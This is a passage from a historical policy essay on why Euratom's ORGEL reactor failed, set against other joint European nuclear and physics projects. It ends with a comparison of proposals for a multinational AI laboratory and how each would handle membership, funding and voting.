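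Canada, Euratom and the United States had begun to work together on organic coolants by then. Americans attended the annual meeting of the Canadian and Euratom teams near Los Angeles in June 1962. But deposits kept forming in the Idaho reactor, and in December the AEC cut back the program. It also canceled a second, more advanced test reactor, which was almost finished but never received fuel. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the AEC had decided that organic cooling could not improve on water-cooled or breeder reactors.

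Engineers could have solved some of the technical problems. Leny and Orlowski say that they and the Canadians had expected the deposits, because the Americans had neglected to purify the coolant. The American Nuclear Society's *Organic cooled reactors* attributes the hardened coolant at Piqua to a simple flow fault that left some of the liquid too hot for too long. The AEC could give up organic cooling even if it thought the technology could work, as long as it considered water-cooled reactors a better use of the money.

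The German power companies did not take up the 150 MWe offer. Canada shifted effort from organic cooling to a heavy-water reactor cooled by boiling ordinary water. By the end of 1963 ORGEL was much more isolated than at the start, and its critics in the Community had a new argument.

The AEC then changed its mind. In the first half of 1964, engineers at Oak Ridge, one of its main laboratories, reported very favorably on combining organic cooling with a heavy-water moderator, as ORGEL did. On 24 July the AEC launched the Heavy Water Organic-Cooled Reactor project, with Atomics International and Combustion Engineering as the main contractors. The project's first-year budget was equivalent to 20 million u.a., while ORGEL cost about 15 million in an average year, including staff.

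The AEC also leased half of WR-1, the organic-cooled test reactor Canada was building, and took over most of the Canadian research. Atomics International then drew up plans for reactors producing up to about 8,000 megawatts of heat, about ten times what a 250 MWe ORGEL station would have produced.

### Seaborg's offer

Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, brought his offer of cooperation to the Euratom Commission less than seven weeks after the launch. He congratulated the Commission on continuing with a good design when others had given up, and said he hoped a vigorous American effort would reduce ORGEL's lead. The people working on ORGEL saw this as a second chance.

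The Commission and the governments then took two and a half years without giving a final answer:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 September 1964 | Seaborg makes the offer in Brussels |
| 16 February 1965 | The Commission sends a provisional reply |
| 4 May 1965 | The Commission first proposes cooperation to the Council |
| 11 November 1965 | It urges the Council again |
| 21 March 1966 | It sends the Council a draft agreement |
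| 8 June 1966 | It adds a table listing the fields of cooperation |
| December 1966 to February 1967 | It sends revised versions of the table |
| 9 March 1967 | The AEC announces the end of its project |

Guzzetti blames French opposition, while Leny and Orlowski say only that the members could not agree on the content. The two accounts are compatible, but the dates suggest that France was not the only cause. The Commission took almost eight months to put the offer to the Council, and another ten to send a draft agreement. Whether by choice or not, it also sent both at bad times. The offer arrived in the month when the foreign ministers were quarreling over Euratom's purpose. The draft agreement arrived during the "empty chair" crisis, when France boycotted Council meetings from the summer of 1965 until January 1966.

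Some of the technology that France wanted to protect reached the United States anyway. The AEC bought large quantities of SAP, the aluminum material used for ORGEL's cladding, from Montecatini, which had developed it under a Euratom contract.

In return, an agreement might have let Euratom's engineers at Ispra test some of their fuel in WR-1 while they waited for their own reactor, ESSOR. WR-1 went into service in November 1965, more than three years before ESSOR reached full power, and the Americans controlled half of WR-1's test space.

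The AEC canceled the project despite excellent technical results, because of its budget and a shortage of engineers caused by the boom in light-water orders. Leny and Orlowski write that the Americans dismantled the project as energetically as they had set it up.

This is good evidence that more money and simpler procedures would not have been enough for ORGEL. The American project had both, and it lasted less than three years. The shortage of engineers shows particularly clearly how a successful design can draw resources away from its rivals before they can compete for customers.

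The AEC's decision to stop is limited evidence for this view, because the AEC had less reason than Europe to persevere. It owned enrichment plants, so a reactor that could run on natural uranium gave the United States no extra independence. European governments that valued independence enough could have continued. The AEC's project also ended before a power station was built, so no utility had the chance to accept or refuse one.

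### National reactors that failed

France had spent well over a decade pursuing that kind of independence. In the 1960s the French argued over whether to keep their gas-graphite reactors or adopt American light-water reactors, a dispute known across the Community as the war of the reactor systems. The CEA defended the French design. Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, increasingly preferred light water because it expected the American reactors to be cheaper.

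Euratom did not take sides. In a forecast of nuclear development published in 1966, its Commission found no decisive advantage in either reactor type. Guzzetti thinks this neutrality helped nobody to decide and did not improve the Commission's reputation for independence.

In November 1969, under de Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou, France decided to stop using gas-graphite reactors in new power stations. The decision came less than five months after ORGEL ended, when Euratom no longer had a reactor of its own to offer its members. According to CVCE, Emanuele Gazzo, editor of the news agency Agence Europe, hoped the decision would revive Euratom by removing the main technical quarrel among its members.

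France made its decision for military reasons as well as cost. The gas-graphite reactors had also produced plutonium for weapons, but the military program had reached its main goals by 1969, so France could choose its power stations for their electricity alone.

Britain and France had tried for 15 years to make gas-graphite reactors the basis of nuclear power around the world. The last order came from Spain, which bought a French station in 1967. Ten years later no manufacturer was offering the type, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Britain built several stations with the type's successor, the AGR, but never sold one abroad.

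Heavy-water reactors did little better. In lecture slides, ICTP, a physics center in Trieste, lists programs in Canada, the United States, Britain, Japan, Sweden, Italy and Germany. France had one too. Most produced a prototype or a small station and went no further:

| Design | Country | Coolant | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL4, at Brennilis | France | Carbon dioxide | One station, closed in 1985 |
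| Niederaichbach | West Germany | Carbon dioxide | One station, closed in 1974 after less than two years |
| MZFR, at Karlsruhe | West Germany | Pressurized heavy water | Closed in 1984; Siemens sold larger versions to Argentina |
| SGHWR, at Winfrith | Britain | Boiling ordinary water | One prototype, closed in 1990 |
| Cirene, at Latina | Italy | Boiling ordinary water | Built but never operated |
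| Marviken | Sweden | Boiling heavy water | Abandoned in 1970 before loading fuel |
| CANDU | Canada | Pressurized heavy water | A series of stations at home and some exports |

These designs belonged to national programs, and some were generously funded. Leny and Orlowski cite a figure of £600 million (about 1,700 million u.a.) for Britain's heavy-water reactor and the advanced versions of the AGR up to March 1968, more than eleven times the cost of ORGEL. The British heavy-water prototype started up in 1968, and its designers hoped to sell the type to countries that needed stations of less than 500 MWe. The government chose the design for Britain's next power stations in 1974 but dropped it within four years, without building any of the stations.

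Siemens did better with its design, which used pressurized heavy water in a steel vessel. Argentina ordered a station of about 300 MWe in 1968. Resources says this made West Germany the only European country to have sold a reactor outside Europe in the previous decade. But Siemens was also building light-water reactors, and German utilities bought those.

Some of these failures are weaker evidence for the market explanation than others. Cirene was still unfinished when Italians turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Niederaichbach had serious technical problems of its own. Heavy-water research was split among so many designs partly because of the national rivalry that had hurt ORGEL. In 1969 Leny and Orlowski counted six versions, which they thought were far too many for any to have a serious chance. They regretted that ORGEL had been dropped without any general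 decision about the others.

Still, it is hard to see why ORGEL would have been the exception. Several of its rivals had a working station to show customers but attracted hardly any.

### How Euratom helped the winning side

Six of the seven national power stations Euratom helped pay for used American light-water reactors. They were Garigliano in Italy, Chooz on the French-Belgian border, Dodewaard in the Netherlands, and Gundremmingen, Lingen and Obrigheim in West Germany. The seventh, Latina in Italy, used a British reactor. Three of the seven, including Chooz and Gundremmingen, came under Euratom's 1958 agreement with the United States.

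The agreement also included research on improving light-water reactors, making their fuel cheaper and reusing the plutonium. Euratom and the United States planned to spend $50 million each on this in the first five years. ORGEL's ten-year research budget, excluding staff and the two reactors at Ispra, was 33 million u.a.

French officials objected that Euratom was promoting American designs at the expense of the French one. The Germans disliked the arrangement because they thought it gave hidden subsidies to national projects. But the payments for the power stations were modest. Five contracts signed in 1965 totaled about 3.7 million units of account, so Euratom can hardly have determined which reactor Europe would buy.

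It probably made more difference to who in Europe learned to build light-water reactors. The idea for the Chooz station came from French and Belgian engineers who had toured American reactors in 1957. EDF saw a way to gain experience without depending on the CEA, but de Gaulle's new government was wary of international nuclear projects. Euratom and the Belgian economics minister, Jean Rey, pressed for the station and got agreement in November 1958. Framatome, a French company founded that year to build pressurized-water reactors under license from Westinghouse, worked on it with Belgian firms.

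Chooz started up in 1967 and soon broke down. In January 1968 operators found that bolts had shaken loose from a steel shield inside the reactor vessel, and that the debris had badly damaged two steam generators. The repairs lasted until March 1970. France committed itself to pressurized water while Chooz, its only reactor of that type, was shut down.

Such a failure would probably have ended a design that existed only as one prototype, but the pressurized-water reactor survived it easily. Similar, less serious damage had occurred at the American station on which Chooz was modeled and at Trino in Italy. Westinghouse could send specialists from Trino to help, and it shared the repair bill with Framatome and a Belgian manufacturer. Engineers concluded that particular parts were at fault and did not question the reactor type. Many of the people who had worked at Chooz moved to the much larger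 French and Belgian stations that followed.

Framatome built France's light-water reactors in the following decades. In West Germany, AEG and Siemens merged their nuclear businesses in 1969 to form Kraftwerk Union (KWU). AEG had worked with General Electric's technology and Siemens with Westinghouse's. KWU became the Community's most important nuclear company and competed with American firms in Europe and sometimes elsewhere. Guzzetti concludes that Germany gained more than any other member from Euratom and its agreements with the United States.

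The three wise men had recommended much the same course in 1957. Euratom therefore had some success in creating a European nuclear industry, but that success went to national companies and did not involve the reactor that Euratom's own laboratories had worked on for ten years.

### What Canada had

CANDU is the strongest evidence against the idea that no heavy-water reactor could have survived. Bupp and Derian considered it the only remaining potential competitor to light-water reactors by the end of 1975. It ran on natural uranium, and the ORGEL team's own figures suggested that a natural-uranium ORGEL would have performed about as well.

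Canada also began with a much smaller economy than the Six combined. Its main advantage was that it had a customer for its reactors. Ontario Hydro, the publicly owned electricity company of Canada's largest province, worked with the state company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) on a small demonstration station that started up in 1962. It then took part in a 200 MWe prototype and in 1964 committed to large units at Pickering, near Toronto. ORGEL's managers, by contrast, did not present their whole project to the European power companies until October 1965.

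Ontario Hydro's orders gave CANDU some of the advantages that American orders gave light-water reactors. AECL could build several units of the same type, correct its mistakes and count on a buyer for the next one. CANDU did not need to beat light water everywhere as long as one large utility kept choosing it.

AECL had also concentrated on heavy water from the beginning. Canada had plenty of uranium and no enrichment plant, so it had less reason than the United States to choose light water. At first it was willing to depend on American heavy water, but when its power program outgrew that supply, it built several heavy-water plants of its own from 1966. A European program would have had to do the same, but Euratom never had the orders to justify them.

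CANDU was also a less ambitious design than ORGEL. It used uranium oxide fuel in zirconium alloy, materials that engineers knew far better than ORGEL's carbide and SAP, and kept heavy water as the coolant despite its cost. Even when the Canadians planned an organic-cooled reactor, they could have used fuel and channels already developed for CANDU by running the coolant at a lower temperature. Euratom began with new materials throughout and had no older design to return to.

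Euratom could have joined the Canadians in developing CANDU. Its ten-year agreement with AECL took effect in November 1959, and each side was to contribute up to 5 million u.a. to joint research in the first five years. The agreement explicitly covered reactors that used heavy water as both moderator and coolant, as CANDU did. But once Euratom had chosen ORGEL, the partners directed the joint work toward organic cooling. Euratom wanted a reactor that belonged to the Community, and a share in a Canadian one would not have given it that.

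It might have been the better choice commercially, but it would still have needed a large European customer like Ontario Hydro. EDF was the obvious candidate, since it bought nearly all of France's power stations. But EDF was trying to abandon an expensive natural-uranium reactor that the CEA had chosen for it, and probably would not have welcomed another from Brussels. The German utilities preferred American technology. A joint order from several countries would have required their governments to agree on a common industrial policy, which they had failed to do since 1957.

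So the market explanation does not hold for every heavy-water reactor, because a determined government with a loyal utility could keep one in use. It is much more convincing for ORGEL's organic-cooled design. Canada had the customer, the heavy water and an organic-cooled test reactor that ran until 1985, but it never built an organic-cooled power station. It departed from its standard design once, with a 250 MWe station at Gentilly in Quebec cooled by boiling ordinary water. That reactor produced the equivalent of only about six months at full power before it closed in the late 1970s, and Canada went back to building CANDUs cooled by heavy water.

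## What other joint nuclear and physics projects show

ORGEL faced competing national programs, slow procedures and a strong commercial rival all at once, so its own history cannot show which of them mattered most. Other European projects of the period had some of these problems but not others. Euratom helped pay for the first four in this table, and governments set up the last three outside it:

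| Project | Members | Money | Site | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon, an experimental reactor, 1959–1976 | Twelve countries, six of them through Euratom | £47.3 million; Euratom paid 43.3% | Winfrith, England | The signatories, who had to agree on each extension |
| Fusion associations, from 1959 | Euratom and national laboratories | 31 million u.a. for 1963–1967 | The national laboratories | A joint committee for each contract |
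| Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment, from 1978 | The Community, Sweden and Switzerland | 135 million u.a. to build | Culham, England | Its own management; ministers chose the site |
| Fast-reactor associations, from 1962 | Euratom and the French, German and Italian programs | 73 million u.a., later 91 million | National centers, including Cadarache and Karlsruhe | A joint committee for each contract, with a veto for each side |
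| Eurochemic, a plant for reprocessing used fuel, from 1957 | Thirteen countries and private partners | $35.75 million to build | Mol, Belgium | A company board |
| CERN, a physics laboratory, from 1954 | Twelve countries at first | Contributions based on national income | Geneva | A council with one vote per country, mostly by majority |
| Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, from 1970 | Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands | One third of the shares each | Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands at first | Governments unanimously on some questions, company boards on the rest |

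### Dragon and its British host

Dragon was the first experimental high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. Its fuel, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Dragon Project*, consisted of tiny ceramic-coated pellets mixed with graphite and pressed into blocks. Helium carried the heat away and left the reactor at 750°C, about twice the temperature of ORGEL's coolant. Dragon ran successfully from 1966 to 1975, producing 20 megawatts of heat.

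The twelve countries agreed on the project in 1959, the year Euratom's engineers began planning ESSOR, and had a working reactor about three years before ESSOR reached full power. A large membership therefore did not prevent them from building a reactor in reasonable time. However, Dragon's members had the advantage of using an existing British nuclear center, and the experienced British Atomic Energy Authority operated the reactor for them.

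It was also a cheap way for Euratom to take part in reactor development. The project cost £31.25 million over its first eleven years. Euratom's share would have been about £13.5 million (32 to 38 million u.a., depending on the exchange rate), roughly a quarter of what it spent on ORGEL.

The arrangement's weakness was that the members had to keep renewing it. They had done so five times by April 1975, when Dragon's board asked for another five years. Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, described what followed in a letter to the chairman of a European Parliament committee that had protested against Dragon's closure. Hansard (1976), the record of the British parliament, reproduces the letter.

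Britain was the largest single contributor to Dragon. In July 1974 its government decided it could not afford substantial work on high-temperature reactors while it was launching a heavy-water design, completing its advanced gas-cooled reactors and working on fast reactors. By September 1975 the nuclear industry, the electricity boards and the unions had all advised that extending the project would not be worth the cost to Britain. Meanwhile, inflation was using up Dragon's money, and staff on loan from other laboratories were entitled to three months' notice.

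Britain offered to keep paying its existing share until June 1976 if the others did the same. The Germans asked for an extension to the end of the year, and Britain agreed on condition that new financing was in sight by March. The proposal failed in Brussels. Benn concluded that none of the partners would pay substantially more, even though some of them had a much greater interest in the reactor than Britain.

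Benn was defending his own decision, and the other governments might have given a different account. But his account fits the view that a joint project suffers when members have their own programs to pay for. He had to choose between Dragon and three national reactor types, and he chose the national ones, including the heavy-water design that Britain soon abandoned.

Dragon had no obvious customer either. The British government told Parliament that the electricity boards had no place for a high-temperature reactor in their plans (Hansard, 1975). National high-temperature reactors did little better. The Fort St Vrain power station in the United States and the THTR power station in West Germany both closed early, in 1989 (Nuclear Engineering International). Dragon might therefore not have led to commercial success even if its members had kept it going.

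### The same contract for fast reactors and for fusion

The best comparison is within Euratom, which in the 1960s used contracts of association for both fast reactors and fusion, with mostly the same governments. Under these contracts it joined national projects, so it did not have to build a laboratory or recruit a complete team, but the national programs controlled the daily work.

Nau (1972), in *The Practice of Interdependence in the Research and Development Sector*, used committee minutes and interviews with officials to reconstruct how the fast-reactor contracts worked. A committee with equal numbers from the Commission and the national program oversaw each contract. Decisions needed a majority that included at least one member from each side, so either side could block a decision by voting together. The head of each project was also the head of the national program. Another group was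 supposed to coordinate the French, German and Italian contracts, but it had no decision-making power and no regular meeting schedule.

No association spent more than 10 percent of its funds outside its own country. France came closest to that figure by giving work to Belgian and Dutch firms, while Germany spent barely 1 percent abroad and Italy spent nothing. When a Belgian firm underbid the German company ALKEM for one contract, ALKEM matched the price and got the work, but its costs then rose by 75 percent.

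The partners also exchanged few people. Euratom's own staff moved freely into the national teams, but only one French researcher went to Karlsruhe, and no Germans were officially assigned to Cadarache, the site of the Rapsodie reactor. The German research ministry followed a rule that anything it did internationally, it had to do at home on at least twice the scale. A German newsletter had warned that close cooperation with the more advanced French program could turn German scientists into "mere handymen of their French colleagues".

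The contracts covered everything up to a prototype power station but not the prototype itself, the stage at which companies would begin to compete for orders. A partner that wanted to build one had to propose it to the association first, and could go ahead alone if the other side lacked the money. Germany went on to plan a prototype with Belgium and the Netherlands, taking 70 percent of the shares to their 15 percent each. France developed its own, Phénix. *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, a conference paper on the French and Italian industries, describes the Commission's efforts until 1969 to build a 1,000-megawatt station under the Community. French, Italian and West German electricity companies eventually chose to build one outside it.

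Euratom's money helped France build and run a successful experimental reactor, but its contracts added to national programs without combining them.

In fusion, which aims to get energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, the same kind of contract gradually produced a joint program. Guéron wanted to concentrate the work at the Joint Research Centre or let the CEA coordinate it. Donato Palumbo, who ran the fusion department, thought Euratom should coordinate existing laboratories instead. Euratom first signed a contract with the CEA, which could subcontract to others, and the Italian laboratory at Frascati joined on those terms in 1960. The Germans, who were probably ahead of the French in fusion, refused to work under the French. Euratom therefore made separate contracts with everyone, and by the end of 1962 the program included five laboratories in four countries.

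The heads of these laboratories met regularly in a liaison group. From the early 1970s Euratom paid a larger share, 45 percent, of the cost of three new machines in France, Germany and Italy. Guzzetti also gives much of the credit to a scheme under which about a thousand researchers worked in one another's laboratories for between two and eighteen months. Curli (2022), in *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*, similarly finds that the contracts helped create and train a European community of fusion scientists. Euratom renewed the contracts after a year's suspension during the crisis of the late 1960s.

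The form of the contract therefore did not by itself determine whether cooperation succeeded. Commercial prospects probably mattered more, since nobody expected to sell a fusion power station for decades, while German and French companies hoped to sell fast reactors fairly soon. Fusion also received less than half as much money under the second program, and at first it had no large common machine for the governments to fight over.

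### JET and the fight over where to build it

The partners in Europe's fusion program fought once they had a large machine to share. In 1968 Soviet scientists announced much better results from a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot gas in place with magnetic fields. The European laboratories soon began to plan a tokamak too large for any of them to build alone, the Joint European Torus. A working group started in 1971, and by autumn 1973 about thirty scientists from several countries were designing the machine. Euratom was to pay 80 percent of the construction cost, the host country 10 percent and the associated laboratories the remaining 10 percent.

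The search for a JET site began in May 1974 with a questionnaire to the laboratories. Ispra came out best on its criteria, such as power supply and safety. But scientists and politicians outside Italy resisted, because Ispra had a reputation for unreliable research after the crisis of the 1960s. Ispra, the center that ORGEL was supposed to justify, thus lost JET partly because of how Euratom's reactor program had ended.

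The choice narrowed to Garching in West Germany and Culham in Britain. The research ministers met six times, the foreign ministers twice and the heads of government once before they settled on Culham on 25 October 1977. By Guzzetti's account, the decision came about because Britain had helped rescue passengers from a hijacked Lufthansa plane at Mogadishu that month, which made the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, willing to settle several disputes with Britain.

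The governments also disagreed about how to run the project. France, Germany and Britain wanted an ordinary company, as independent as possible from the Commission, which they blamed for earlier failures in nuclear research. The smaller countries wanted Euratom involved so that the large ones could not dominate. The two sides compromised on a joint undertaking, a form the Euratom Treaty already allowed, and gave it its own management. Scientists who joined JET had a guaranteed right to return to their old laboratories with their pension rights intact, which addressed one of the fears that had hurt recruitment in the 1960s.

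After that, JET went well. It produced its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in June 1983, on schedule and within budget. In November 1991 it generated two megawatts of fusion power for two seconds, which nobody had done before. The American national machine at Princeton did not overtake it until December 1993.

JET shows that a joint laboratory could reach the front of its field and stay there for a time, even within Euratom's legal framework, which counts against the idea that the Treaty made every large project unworkable. But JET's success partly supports Leny's complaints about organization, because the members gave JET a single purpose and much more independence than ORGEL had. Unlike ORGEL, JET also grew out of national laboratories that wanted it and supplied its staff.

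### CERN's success, and its attempt at fusion

CERN's founders wanted to build the most powerful particle accelerator in the world, which no single European country could easily afford. That accelerator started up in 1960, and CERN now operates the world's largest accelerator complex. Its convention limits it to fundamental research without military applications. Members had no reactor companies to protect in this field, and they could share their results because everyone was going to publish them anyway.

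CERN's experience with fusion makes it easier to test why CERN succeeded. *Fusion divided* (Hof 2025) describes how CERN's managers tried to enter the field in 1958. The main accelerator was two years from completion, the managers worried about losing good engineers afterward, and Euratom had money to offer. They proposed a joint study group with Euratom that might recommend a European fusion center.

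Members that did not belong to Euratom vetoed the first proposal. Britain, which had one of the three leading fusion programs, wanted to limit the group to an informal survey. Patrick Blackett, a British scientific adviser, had warned that the subject went beyond basic research and could lead to disputes over patents. The group met, with American observers, and helped laboratories exchange reports and avoid repeating each other's work, but it did not produce a joint program. Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, and John Adams, the CERN engineer who had led the study group, became its first director.

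CERN's members were cooperating successfully on accelerators at the same time, so the obstacle was not a lack of experience with joint research. Fusion had military connections, and until that year many people had hoped it would soon lead to a power station. Hof attributes the failure mainly to national priorities and competition for influence. Guzzetti gives more weight to science. In his account, the study group concluded in March 1959 that a fusion reactor was too distant to justify large equipment or a common laboratory. Both may be right, but Hof's evidence shows that governments can compete over research long before it yields a commercial product.

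### Eurochemic and the national reprocessing plants

Eurochemic was much closer to the market. Thirteen countries founded it in December 1957 to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel at the plant in Mol. That plant had once been part of the plans for Euratom. The countries and their private partners, mainly electricity producers, first set aside $21.4 million for construction and later raised this to $35.75 million. Belgium, France and Germany together held more than half the shares.

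The plant worked, reprocessing 181.5 tonnes of natural and low-enriched uranium between 1966 and 1974, according to a Eurochemic brochure. Of this, 95.5 tonnes came from commercial reactors. The plant also trained many of Europe's specialists. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency praises this training in its summary of *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90*, but says that Eurochemic was unable to promote a joint industrial policy.

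France and Germany left soon after the plant opened because they wanted to develop industrial reprocessing themselves. Eurochemic's website calls international cooperation the company's Achilles heel for this reason. The plant had a capacity of about 60 tonnes a year, too little to compete with the large national plants that followed.

Eurochemic is probably the clearest case of national programs undermining a joint one. The technology had a future, and companies in the member countries kept using it, but the shareholders with the most to gain preferred to use it on their own. Eurochemic's small size also mattered, but France and Germany might have enlarged the plant if they had wanted a joint industry.

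### How Urenco reached the market

Urenco shows that joint projects don't always fail once members can make money separately. Uranium enrichment was commercially valuable and militarily sensitive, and European governments had already failed several times to do it together. According to *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the French project with Germany and Italy that de Gaulle ended in 1958 had included an enrichment plant. When Germany and Italy proposed a common plant in 1966, Britain and France did not want to share their methods with the Germans.

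Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had meanwhile each developed gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate slightly heavier uranium atoms from lighter ones. According to *The Urenco enrichment plants* (Chamberlain, 1977), each country had worked on them for more than ten years and had reached the stage of building a pilot plant before the three merged their work. Each could therefore judge roughly what it would get from the others and had something to contribute in return.

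They signed a treaty at Almelo in March 1970. Benn, then the minister of technology, had told the British parliament about it the previous December (Hansard, 1969). The three countries would hold equal shares in two companies. One, based in Britain, would run the plants, and the other, based in Germany, would design and build them. The first two plants would be in Britain and the Netherlands, so each partner got something substantial. The partners settled this kind of fair return once, at the start, so they did not have to argue over every contract.

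The treaty text, in the UK Government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), has several other rules that Euratom lacked:

- No member may exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, or help anyone else to do so.
- A member that wants to start a new commercial research program on centrifuges must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept.
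- The companies must meet an order from a member's customers if that country supplies whatever extra money the others will not.
- No member may leave during the first ten years, and after that it must give a year's notice.

The ban on rival programs removed the main problem that had hurt Eurochemic and the fast-reactor associations. The rule on orders let one country expand production without waiting for the others to agree to pay.

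Urenco's governments nevertheless kept the unanimity rule that Leny blamed for many of ORGEL's troubles. A committee of the three countries must agree unanimously on safeguards, secrecy, exports and the sites of major plants, among other matters. But the companies could decide for themselves when to expand beyond the initial capacity, and Benn promised as little government supervision as such a sensitive technology allowed. Unanimity seems to have been workable because only three governments had to agree and they did not have to adopt a new program every few years.

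Urenco operated the world's first commercial centrifuge plants and had nearly 30 percent of the world enrichment market at the end of 2012, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). It now has plants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Urenco's *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026) put its orders for future deliveries at €27.3 billion.

France did not join and instead organized a competing company, Eurodif, to enrich uranium by the older method of gaseous diffusion. France held just over half the shares, and Italy, Belgium, Spain and later Iran held the rest. SIPRI explains that France needed the partners for their capital and as assured customers. European countries still competed in enrichment, but now mainly through two joint companies.

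Urenco had advantages that no agreement could have given ORGEL. Demand for enriched uranium was growing quickly, partly because of the light-water reactors that had beaten ORGEL, and Urenco's members expected centrifuges to be cheaper than gaseous diffusion. Power companies could buy Urenco's uranium for reactors they already had, whereas buying an ORGEL station would have committed them to an unfamiliar design for decades.

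Joint ownership still restricts what one member can do. Britain has asked Urenco to support its military enrichment program, but the other partners are unlikely to approve, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026).

### Programs that states join one by one

From 1969 Euratom used supplementary programs for projects that only some governments wanted. Each government chose which programs to join and pay for. For example, only the Dutch and German governments took part in the program that operated the high-flux reactor at Petten.

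This design spares a country from paying for research it does not want, and gives it less reason to demand contracts in return. Petten could keep its reactor running even though most of the Six had no interest in it. But the project depends heavily on the few countries that do join. If one of two partners leaves, the other must find half the money or close the project. Unlike Urenco's treaty, supplementary programs also did nothing to stop members from running rival projects.

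Contracts of association have almost the opposite weakness. National laboratories carry on the work, so it can survive a crisis in the joint body, but they have little reason to merge. In fusion, they eventually built the next machine together because none could afford it alone.

### Which explanation each case supports

| Project | Distance from the market | Did members run rivals? | Outcome | Explanation it mainly supports |
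|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | Medium | Yes, other reactor types | Technical success, then closure | National programs; also the market |
| Fusion associations | Very far | Yes, but they coordinated them | Lasting program | National programs, because cooperation held where no industry was at stake |
| JET | Very far | Smaller machines only | World-leading results | Partly organization |
| Fast-reactor associations | Fairly close | Yes | Useful research, separate prototypes | National programs |
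| Eurochemic | Close | Yes, after the main partners left | Trained specialists, then closure | National programs |
| CERN | None intended | Not its main concern | Lasting success | National programs, for the same reason as fusion |
| Urenco | Very close | The treaty banned commercial ones | Commercial success | National programs and organization, because its rules removed the rivalry |

National rivalry explains more of these cases than either alternative. Organization also mattered, mostly where it changed how members behaved toward the joint project. The cases are less useful for judging whether ORGEL could have beaten light-water reactors, because only Dragon was a joint attempt at a new reactor that lost its place in the market.

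Seven projects are also too few to settle the question, and they are not independent, since the same governments took part in most of them and three involve fusion. They are well known partly because of how they turned out, which makes it easy to pick out features that seem to explain the result. Joint proposals that never got started, like the early enrichment plants, leave less of a record.

Success also meant something different for each project. CERN had to produce good physics, Urenco had to sell enriched uranium, and Dragon proved most of what its engineers set out to prove before it closed. By Dragon's standard, parts of ORGEL's research also succeeded. Nau noticed the same problem with fast reactors. He wrote that if he had counted scientific meetings and exchanges of reports, he might have concluded that Western Europe's researchers had never been closer.

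## The case that a multinational AI laboratory could stay at the frontier

People who want a joint AI laboratory disagree about what it should achieve. Some want it to match the frontier, the level of the most capable AI models. Others want it to be the only project working at the frontier, so that nobody has to race. A third group mainly wants it to do safety or scientific research, which may not need the most capable models.

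The laboratory's aim determines which countries have to join and what they have to spend or give up. If the aim is to match the frontier, the laboratory can leave out the United States, but it has to keep up with American companies year after year. If the aim is a monopoly, the United States has to join, and the members have to give up their own projects. A research laboratory could start with a few willing countries and much less money.

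In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed MAGIC, which would be the only institution its members allowed to develop advanced AI. The same year, Ho and colleagues reviewed several possible international bodies, including a joint project for safety research. More recent proposals give more detail about funding and voting, but many mix these aims.

### Who would join, pay and decide

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organization, is the most complete European plan. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing capacity but not enough of either to reach the frontier alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look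 like* (2026) describes a project led by the United States. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

| | CERN for AI | Bridge-power partnership | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and associated states, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Mid-sized economies; no list | The United States and eight allies; others can buy in |
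| Money | €30–35 billion over three years, from the EU, governments and companies | No total | Members and companies buy shares; no total |
| Compute (processing capacity) | Hubs in member countries | Mainly public centers in member countries | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Decisions | Votes partly weighted by investment; a supermajority for major questions | No voting rule | Votes by shareholding; two thirds for major questions |
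| Members' own projects | No limits | No limits | No large training runs without permission |

About €25 billion of the funding for CERN for AI would go to data centers. The total comes from the International Center for Future Generations' earlier report, *CERN for AI*, which made trustworthy AI the laboratory's main mission.

Petropoulos and colleagues want national politicians on the laboratory's board. They think AI is already so political that a board of scientists would only push governments into using their influence behind the scenes. But the board would keep out of daily business, and an executive director would choose the other directors and run the laboratory. No single government would have a veto, as governments did in Euratom's Council.

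The laboratory would pay for many risky research programs, assuming that success in about one in ten would justify the cost of them all. At least a quarter of its staff spending and compute would go to basic research, because Petropoulos and colleagues expect quick commercial work to crowd it out otherwise. They also want programs that companies and universities are unlikely to take on. That rule is sensible for a research laboratory, but it could steer this one away from the most capable general models, which companies are already competing to build. They hope the laboratory will eventually push the frontier of these models, though not necessarily at the start.

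Abecassis and colleagues are clearer about wanting to match the frontier, but they leave the budget and voting rules to the founding governments. They recommend a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, so that each has enough good researchers. National companies would adapt the joint models for particular uses. Members could keep their existing programs, but the plan works best if they stop paying for separate frontier models.

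### An American majority

The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares in Intelsat for AGI. The other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent.

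The United States could therefore settle most questions alone. But major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others.

The draft treaty attached to the proposal is weaker because it leaves out the condition about the founders. Only countries can vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the votes attached to it lapsed, the American share of the vote would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent, just enough to decide everything.

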